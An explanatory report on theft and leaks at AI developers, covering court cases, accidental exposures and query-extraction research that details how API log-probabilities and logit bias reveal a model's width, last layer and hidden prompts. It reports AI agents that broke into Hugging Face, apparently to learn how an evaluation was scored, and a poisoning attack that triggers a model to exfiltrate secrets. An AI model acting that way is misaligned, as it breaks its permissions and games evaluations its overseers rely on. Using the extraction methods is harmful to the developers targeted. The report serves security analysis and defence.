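# Leaks and unauthorised access at AI developers, and how firms and governments share the defence

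## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose models, which are programs that write text and code, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, puts the cost of building a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That money produces information, in the form of files, code and know-how, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Security specialists call this a breach of confidentiality. They treat it separately from sabotaging a model or knocking a service offline, though the same intruder could attempt all three.

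### From raw data to a released model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. Training runs the network through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights slightly when it gets one wrong. The final file of weights holds what the model has learnt, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish the file, making the model open-weight. If the model is closed-weight, the developer keeps control of the file, and customers receive only answers to questions they type into an app or send from their own software through an application programming interface (API).

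To build a model, developers and their contractors first collect text, images and audio, much of it from the open web, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run this data through the network for weeks or months. Engineers save the weights at intervals so that a hardware fault does not wipe out the whole run. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a working model. In post-training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Many of a model's refusals, for instance to help with a weapon, come from this stage. Staff and outside testers probe the model for dangerous abilities and for ways round its safeguards. This testing produces private test questions and a written record of weak points. Finally, engineers add filters and a chat interface and release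 the model as a product, though employees may have been using it internally well before then.

Developers accumulate know-how at every stage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. An insight may concern the network's architecture, the cleaning of data, the scoring of answers in post-training, or a cheaper way to run the finished model. Development artefacts are everything else that builds up during development, apart from the weights: code, logs of training runs, evaluation sets (the private test questions) and credentials (the passwords and access keys that open the developer's systems).

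These assets differ a good deal in size and in how many people need them. The sizes below come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues and from an earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially beyond the study's estimates.

| Asset | Size | Who needs access | What a thief gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | More than ten terabytes for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to rumour | Data teams and outside labelling firms | Little, where the developer took the data from the web or bought it from a broker; more, where it commissioned the data |
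| Algorithmic insights | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Sometimes a small team, often most researchers and engineers | A better way to build models |
| Code, logs and evaluation sets | Varies; small beside the weights in the case of code | Researchers, engineers, some outside testers | A record of what worked and what failed |
| Checkpoints and final weights | Terabytes for the largest models | Many people use the model, few need to read the file | A working model |
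| Credentials | A line of text | Every employee, and every program that acts for one | Whatever the key opens |
| Access to an unreleased model | No file changes hands | Staff, outside testers, early customers | Use of the model until the developer closes the account |

### What stolen weights and stolen methods are worth

A thief can use weights sooner than anything else on the list. Besides the weights, RAND counted only two requirements, the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. Its 2024 study put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids nearly all of the expense, because training costs far more than running the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini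 Ultra. At RAND's price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers.

A model's safeguards do not last long once its weights are stolen. The developer's filters are part of its product, so the stolen file does not include them. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but a thief can undo it by training the model further on harmful examples. Most of that work is unnecessary if the stolen checkpoint dates from before post-training. Bengio and colleagues compare the danger to that of an open-weight release, whose copies nobody can recall, and add that a theft may happen without any of the precautions that a deliberate release allows. The developer cannot monitor how people use a stolen copy, suspend abusive accounts or send out a fix.

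The large size of a model file helps the defender somewhat, because moving terabytes takes time and gives monitoring software a chance to detect the transfer. Most staff need the model's answers rather than the file, so a developer can also keep the copies in a few guarded places.

An algorithmic insight is hard to contain because it may exist at once as code, in a design document, on a slide for executives and in the heads of the people who thought of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists. Some said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models depend on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

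A stolen method also takes longer to benefit the thief than a stolen model does. The thief needs chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. But the method can stay useful after the model it came from is obsolete. Suppose a rival had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, before researchers published it. The rival would have had no chatbot to run on the day of the theft, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards far more usable.

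A thief could gain a lot from unpublished methods because methods improve so quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a thief who obtained all the unpublished methods from two years of progress would need only roughly an eighth of the computing power. Few thefts would be that complete, and some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else discovers them.

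Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether such a leak harms the public as well as the owner. They take no position on which insights deserve secrecy, and their use of "insight" covers both a method that improves medical reasoning and one that eases work on weapons. The case for secrecy looks clearer for the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, because anyone who steals them gets those abilities.

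Unreleased models attract thieves because they may be more advanced than anything on sale. But according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a model that only employees use is probably no easier to steal than a publicly released one, and possibly harder.

### Five routes out

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 techniques that could help an attacker steal model weights, from password guessing to military takeover, and the 2026 study lists 44 that could help steal insights. Nearly all of them use one of five routes: intrusion, insiders, suppliers, accidental exposure, and copying through the public service.

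In an intrusion, an attacker outside the organisation exploits a software flaw, tricks an employee into giving up a password or tampers with a device (RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer), then uses that access to work towards the asset. Real operations chain several techniques together. The last step is exfiltration, which means moving data out of the organisation's systems without permission. An attacker stealing weights has to get terabytes past the monitoring, though one photograph of a screen may be enough to steal an insight.

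An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier who misuses legitimate access. Insiders don't need to break in, because they already have working credentials and know where things are. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, makes this point about model theft. Outsiders can also gain an insider by bribing or extorting someone with access, or by getting their own candidate hired. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states are seeking US AI technology by recruiting existing staff and applying deceptively for remote jobs, and conventional background checks may not stop them.

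Attackers can reach an AI developer through its suppliers. A developer may rent computers from a cloud provider, send data to a labelling firm, and build on open-source software maintained by outsiders. Each holds some of the developer's information or has a way into its network. The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through software components as highly feasible even for unskilled attackers, because so much AI development relies on open-source code. They thought tampering with hardware before delivery was much harder.

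Accidental exposure starts without an attacker. Someone sets the wrong permissions on a storage folder, leaves a second copy of a file on a less secure machine, or says too much in a conference talk. Internal AI tools have added a new risk, because a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code can repeat restricted material to an employee who is not cleared to see it.

A customer can copy from a model through the public service, without breaching the developer's systems, by sending questions and keeping the answers. Query extraction uses the answers to recover hidden details of the model or pieces of its training data, while distillation uses them to train a second model to imitate the first. A developer that sells public access has to serve customers it doesn't know, so it can monitor and limit this copying but cannot prevent it entirely without shutting down the service.

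### Who would take them

Criminals want something they can sell or hold to ransom, or a capable model that will help with fraud and hacking. Competitors want methods more than most thieves do, since they already have the chips and engineers to use them. States have the most ways to get in, since they can intercept communications, give their operatives legal cover and wait for years. RAND's five grades of attacker range from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with up to $1 billion. Insiders may work for any of these groups or for their own reasons, such as a grudge or a plan to start a company.

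Since 2026, a list of actors has also had to include AI agents that act outside their permissions. An agent is a model with tools that let it carry out long tasks on a computer without instructions at each step. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats malicious insiders and AI systems as the two main threats from models in internal use, and either could lead to an unauthorised copy of the weights. OpenAI's safety framework also calls for safeguards against both.

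An agent that writes a developer's code holds credentials much as an employee does, so some defences against insiders also work on agents, such as narrow permissions and logs of every action, but interviews and the fear of prosecution do not. An outsider could also cause an agent to misbehave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a possible attack in which an outsider plants examples in the training data so that the finished model gathers or sends out secrets when it encounters a trigger.

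### Why the defence has to be shared

No single party sees a whole attack. A developer sees its own logs, a cloud provider sees traffic across the machines it rents to many customers, and a data supplier sees who has been trying to log in to its accounts. If an attacker sends one deceptive email to each of six companies, each company has only one small trace, which a busy security team might dismiss. Governments have other evidence because their intelligence services watch foreign states directly, but developers have no general access to the classified material they collect.

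*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, describes how AI companies and government could share information about an attack. In its example, an intelligence service learns of an email campaign against AI companies and writes a summary that leaves out its secret sources. A lead agency passes the summary to the companies, whose security teams search their logs for signs of the campaign and report back even if they find nothing. The agency removes the companies' names and sends the combined answers to the intelligence service, which can then send more detail to the companies that found something. Without this exchange, the companies would not know what to look for, nor would the intelligence service know how far the campaign had reached.

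Secrecy rules hinder the exchange of intelligence between governments and AI developers. Staff need security clearances to read classified intelligence in full, and companies without a system for vetting employees cannot obtain it, as *AI Security Priorities* points out. Some older firms, including Google, already handle classified data, but newer developers may lack the premises and procedures to do so.

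Developers and governments differ in their powers as much as in their knowledge. A developer can close an account, dismiss an employee or sue, but only governments can prosecute or impose sanctions. A civil suit is unlikely to achieve much against a thief who works for a foreign state or under its protection. Governments do not run the developers' networks, so they cannot revoke a stolen password or move model weights to a safer machine.

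Mitch and colleagues doubt that developers have reason enough to protect themselves against the most capable states, though they take the opposing argument seriously. Developers own the assets, the leading firms are rich and technically able, and several have published security commitments. But the firms are racing one another, security slows them down, and a firm that expects its rivals to spend little on security has less reason to spend much itself. If security fails, the developer loses a commercial lead, while the damage from a dangerous model without safeguards falls largely on people who had no say in how well the developer guarded it.

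## Case reports: thefts, accidental exposures and intrusions

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of an AI model's weights as of December 2025. The cases below that came to light in 2026 involve chip and software designs, source code, internal files and the use of a restricted model, and nobody has confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights in any of them. The best-known loss of weights was a leak by a recipient. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

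The cases that reached a court have the most public detail because prosecutors and plaintiffs had to describe what the accused took and how, but their filings give only one side's account. A jury weighed the evidence against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer in the first case, but xAI's allegations against a former engineer and OpenAI have not reached a jury.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

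Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helped Google's data centres make efficient use of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train models. Google therefore gave him access to confidential documents about the machines and the software that controlled them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded documents to a personal Google Cloud account intermittently from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

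He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded the PDFs. The Department of Justice alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, its March 2024 announcement of the first charges, that this got past Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors transfers out of the company's network. Presumably the system was better at recognising the original documents than new PDFs of their contents.

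Google had many other defences, according to prosecutors. Employees needed a badge to enter a building and two-factor authentication to use their work accounts. The network accepted only registered devices, and Google logged transfers to outside storage services such as Dropbox. It restricted the documents to staff whose jobs related to them, but Ding was one of those staff. Prosecutors had a reason to make the list long, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

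While the uploads were going on, Ding became involved with two Chinese technology companies that Google did not know about. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young company, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said it only had to "replicate and upgrade it".

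Google first caught Ding after he sent more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. It noticed the upload within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave the company. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention his earlier uploads, and Google did not yet look for them.

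Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, reviewed his network activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days in December when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before the flight.

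Google had been collecting the records it needed all along, but it searched them only after Ding gave it a reason to, about nineteen months after the first upload. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the Department of Justice said that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed the deletion statement by then.

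The amount he took depends on who was counting, when, and in what unit:

| Account | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| First indictment, March 2024 | More than 500 files |
| Superseding indictment, February 2025 | More than 1,000 files |
| Prosecutors' totals, as The Wire China reported them | Over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, with 105 alleged trade secrets |
| Department of Justice on the trial evidence, January 2026 | More than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets |

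The figures need not conflict. The last row seems to cover only pages that contained trade secrets, while the 14,000 pages probably include everything in the uploaded documents. Investigators also had more time to examine his accounts before the second indictment than before the first.

The documents described Google's own AI chips, known as tensor processing units, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could have learned from them how to build the kind of machine that trains Google's Gemini model, but could not have run Gemini itself, because none of the seven categories of trade secret in the case was a set of weights. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) noted that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft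 and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

### Theft without proven espionage

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To commit economic espionage, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, so the involvement of a foreign buyer or start-up is not enough by itself.

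On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions and left the theft convictions in place. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The dates were a problem for the prosecution because much of the indictment's evidence about the government came from November and December 2023, at least six months after the main run of uploads had ended. That evidence was a slide presentation that cited Chinese AI policy, an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and a memo about selling to public bodies.

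The judge's view of Ding's competence also counted against the espionage charges. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does little to suggest a state-directed operation. But Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that at the sentencing on 1 September, the same judge described a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property. The two descriptions may be compatible, since someone can copy files persistently without a clear plan for them.

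According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding also had to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Ding's career in technology was over and that the publicity would deter others.

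The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October. Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

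On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, under an early 2023 law against the theft of US trade secrets. Sanctions can reach companies in China that are beyond the reach of a criminal trial in San Francisco, and the government can impose them on its own finding, without a jury. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

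It is still unclear whether the files helped anyone in China, though the theft convictions did not depend on this. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it, and that MiraclePlus had supplied seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies ever investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The denial is hard to reconcile with the indictment's allegation that Ding signed over seven per cent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital. Zhisuan, now defunct, developed a software platform for training models, but nobody has shown publicly how much of it came from Google's documents.

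### xAI, its former engineer and OpenAI

Most people who leave one AI developer for another join a nearby rival, and their old employer's usual remedy is a civil suit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought two such suits over its Grok chatbot. They show that it is harder to pursue the new employer than the person who left.

The first lawsuit was against Xuechen Li, one of xAI's earliest engineers, who allegedly copied confidential files on 25 July 2025. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reported from the court filings that xAI helped him sell some of his shares that same day, because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*. He resigned three days after the sale,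 having sold about $7 million of shares in total.

xAI says its standard security monitoring picked up the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened and two weeks after Li had resigned. The company alleges that he had tried to hide it by deleting his browser history and system logs, and by renaming and compressing files. It also says that he admitted the taking in a handwritten document, at meetings in mid-August that his criminal defence lawyer attended. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) carried the same claim. Li denies wrongdoing, as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reported.

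xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accused Li of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaching California's computer-access law and fraud. After a hearing five days later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found enough evidence for a temporary restraining order and allowed xAI to start collecting evidence early. An order of this kind holds things in place while a case proceeds. It does not settle what Li took or whether he is liable.

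Early detection matters more to an employer bringing a civil case than to a prosecutor. If xAI had found the copying in late February 2027, nineteen months after it happened, Li could have spent well over a year at OpenAI. An injunction cannot make an engineer forget what he has read, and by then it would be hard to separate xAI's ideas from his own or OpenAI's.

xAI filed the second suit in September 2025, this time against OpenAI. In Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), the company's claim was that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its staff to get at confidential information, and had enticed Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to bring source code with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On 15 June she dismissed the new version for good, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade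 secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported.

Judge Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he disclosed trade secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI had treated OpenAI's questions about his work as an attempt to draw out secrets. Lin said that this approach could make employers liable whenever they ask candidates about past jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a harassment campaign by Musk.

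The dismissal is little evidence of whether any xAI files or ideas reached OpenAI. At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would make the defendant liable. Lin thought they would not, because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI itself did. No court has compared the two companies' code or heard witnesses on what the engineers remembered of xAI's work.

*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the difficulty of proving that a rival has used a trade secret inside a complex AI system. Stolen source code may survive as recognisable lines in the rival's program, but a stolen training method leaves a better-performing model, and the rival can credit its own researchers for the improvement. The law firm looks for guidance in older disputes, including a 2019 case in which the self-driving company WeRide accused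 its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its source code and setting up a competitor.

### Anthropic's exposures and a vendor's access

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in the spring of 2026. First, a configuration mistake in the system that manages its website content left nearly 3,000 internal files open to outsiders. Then, because of a packaging mistake in a software release, the company published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. This code was for the program that gives the model tools and instructions, so rivals could study how Anthropic had built the product, but the leak did not include the model itself.

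An accident of this kind leaves less doubt than a theft about what got out, because outsiders can read the material themselves, but it can still be unclear who copied it. The developer can remove the original and ask websites to take down copies, but it cannot get back source code that people have already downloaded.

In April 2026, people reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. There was no sign in the reports that the model's weights had left Anthropic, so the company could cut off the access, but it could not undo anything the users had already learned from the model's answers.

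### Intrusions at Microsoft and Hugging Face

Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a hacking group working for Russian intelligence had been reading some of its corporate email, including messages of senior executives and security and legal staff. The group got in in late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account, and Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January. In March the company added that the intruders had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems.

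Microsoft is a software company that also develops AI, and it reported no theft of model weights in this attack. The attack is still relevant to algorithmic insights, because researchers discuss unpublished methods by email, and an intruder who can read the messages does not have to find the code. The later break-ins also show why the first count of stolen files may be too low, since an intruder can use a password or a system description from one email to get into another system.

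AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

Each firm held evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face could examine the traces on its own systems, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. In late August OpenAI published its report alongside investigations by two outside organisations that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research. An evaluation's answer key and its scoring method would both be useful for cheating on it, and METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how answers were scored rather than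 to copy the key.

### Who gets caught

Ding made himself unusually easy to find. His first uploads had gone unnoticed for a year and a half by the time he uploaded more files from China. He also pitched his company at an investor conference and used Google's name in its promotional material. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar but less blatant behaviour. Without the conference, Google might have accepted the deletion statement and never searched the older logs. A more careful engineer who took the same documents, stayed in the job and did not start a company would probably not appear in any court record.

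Public cases are therefore a poor sample of all thefts. They overcount people who copy files in bulk on company machines and then leave to join or start a competitor, because bulk copying creates logs and a departure gives security staff a reason to read them. They miss people who photograph a screen or remember a method. They are also likely to miss state agents, because a state doesn't need publicity to attract investors and may want its agents to stay in place for years. Copying through a model's public service, such as distillation, looks like customer traffic and rarely appears in these cases.

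A theft that is discovered may still not become public. The company may prefer to keep quiet, unless a law or contract obliges it to report, because disclosure could alarm customers and show other attackers where it is weak. Prosecutors need a suspect within reach and evidence that will stand up in court. Ding was living in California when the FBI searched his home, but he had a ticket to leave the next day. The public record also skews towards accidents, because outsiders can find an exposed file and publish the news whether or not the developer wants them to.

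The cases show several ways defences can fail. An employee with ordinary permissions can get around software that monitors file transfers, a firm can hold proof of a theft for months without looking at it, and access granted to a vendor can extend to people the developer never approved. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often defences fail, how many thefts occur, or what share of thefts states carry out.

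For the same reason, the lack of a confirmed weight theft is only mildly reassuring. It is some evidence that none has happened, because a transfer of terabytes ought to be easier to notice than a transfer of a few PDFs. But if someone had started copying a model in December 2025 and gone unnoticed for as long as Ding did, the developer would not find out until about July 2027.

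## Controlled experiments: recovering model details and training data through queries

Court records contain little about query extraction, but researchers have provided some evidence by trying it themselves, sometimes with the developer's permission. They send a model between a handful and many millions of queries, use the answers to work out something the developer keeps secret, and check the result where they can. They have recovered details of the models, hidden instructions and long passages of training data.

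### How the answers reveal a model's width

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it reduces the text so far to a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. It multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, is a list of scores, one per token. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

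The number d is the model's width. Developers often keep it secret, partly because outsiders can use it to estimate how many weights the model has. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to recover the width of commercial models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported much the same method at the same time.

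The idea works in miniature. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, a width of two, and this table W:

| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −1 |

Three queries produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). An attacker cannot see W or the hidden states, only the scores:

| Query | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
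| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The third row is twice the first row minus the second. Any further query would also give a combination of the first two rows, because the model computes all four scores from only two numbers. The attacker therefore learns that d is 2 by counting the linearly independent rows.

With thousands of queries, a computer counts the independent directions in the table of scores by singular value decomposition. This gives each direction a singular value, which measures how strongly the scores extend in that direction. The singular values in the example are about 6.7, 5.5 and 0, so the scores use two directions. In a real model, rounding errors make the surplus values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop and counts the values before it.

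Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open-weight models, whose widths they could look up. On Pythia 1.4B, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each query, then levelled off at 2,048, the model's width. The method came within one of the true width on five of the six models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

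The same calculation recovers W, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. In the example, doubling every number in the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden state changes the first hidden state to (1, 1). The score for token C is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, as before. The other scores also stay the same, so the attacker cannot tell the altered table from the real one. In general, for any invertible d × d matrix G, the table WG with hidden states G⁻¹h gives the same scores as W with h. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only the scores cannot recover W exactly from a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

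### The test on OpenAI's models

Commercial services did not give customers the full list of scores, but customers could rebuild it using two settings. One returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let a customer add a number to the score of any chosen token, for example to stop a chatbot from using certain words.

An attacker could add the same large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that would otherwise have ranked first. The attacker then subtracted the bias from the gap between each of the four tokens' log-probabilities and that token's, which gave the gap between their original scores. The attacker repeated this across the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, to get every score relative to one reference token, which is enough to find the model's width and last layer.

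With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models that were on sale at the start of 2024:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

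OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To protect the weights, the researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

The attack obtained very little of each model. In LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, just under 2 per cent of the total. In LLaMA 65B, it holds about 0.4 per cent. The last layer cannot generate text on its own, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because those layers involve non-linear steps to which the argument about independent rows does not apply. They expected no immediate practical consequences. But nobody had previously taken exact parameters from a deployed commercial language model, and they did it for less than $20.

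Finlayson and colleagues' result is less certain because they had no confirmation from OpenAI. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. From this they guessed a width of 4,096, reasoning that faulty answers would inflate the count and that developers usually choose powers of two. The second reason is weak because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and some LLaMA models have widths that are not powers of two.

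### What the providers changed

Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of 25 kinds of attack on AI services, also describes providers restricting log-probabilities and logit bias after the 2024 research.

Restricting log-probabilities makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it. If logit bias is still available, an attacker can gradually increase a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals how far the token's score was below the top score. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, mapping the space of possible outputs would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and about $16,000 without them. They thought OpenAI was relying on the higher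 cost to deter attackers. Removing logit bias as well would have stopped every method they knew of, but honest customers would have lost a useful feature.

It is unclear how far the restrictions went. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the specific queries used in 2024. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. Both could be right if OpenAI had blocked the cheapest method but left a slower one available.

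A provider can also disguise a model's width. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes doing this by altering the scores slightly. Carlini and colleagues had earlier added extra dimensions filled with random noise to GPT-2 Small, which made it appear 1,024 wide instead of 768.

Finlayson and colleagues argued against rushing to fix the leak. They said that a rival cannot improve its own model by learning the width of someone else's, whereas customers can use the pattern of outputs as a signature. If the signature changes, the provider has changed the model, perhaps without announcing it. An auditor could also use the signature to catch a company selling an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use. This is a good argument about the width, but it would not hold if a method could expose deeper layers.

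The latest result concerns services that return only the chosen token, without probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding errors to find the scores' actual values, whereas earlier attacks found only the differences between them. Scores of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as scores of 29.875 and 27.875, because the difference is 2 in both cases. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between storable numbers doubles at every power of two. Chen and Gong chose biases that raised both pairs to around 32. The first pair then rounded to a tie and the second did not, so the model could produce a different token in each case.

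Under fixed assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the scores, the method needs at most 52 queries to find the exact scores of two tokens. It worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running models, though only on a small model that the researchers ran themselves. In a separate test, they recovered the output layer of a tiny model, again up to a linear transformation, using only the tokens it chose. A provider can block this leak by subtracting the largest score from all the scores before adding any bias. A thief would gain little from the leak, but it is a reason to doubt that hiding the probabilities is enough while customers can still set the bias.

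### Hidden instructions

Companies usually place a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions, before the customer's input. It may contain rules that took months to write. These instructions affect the probability of every token that follows, so an attacker who can see those probabilities can try to infer the instructions. *Better Language Model Inversion* applies the argument about width to recovering these prompts. For a model of width d, the attacker needs the log-probabilities of only d tokens at each step, because these determine all the others.

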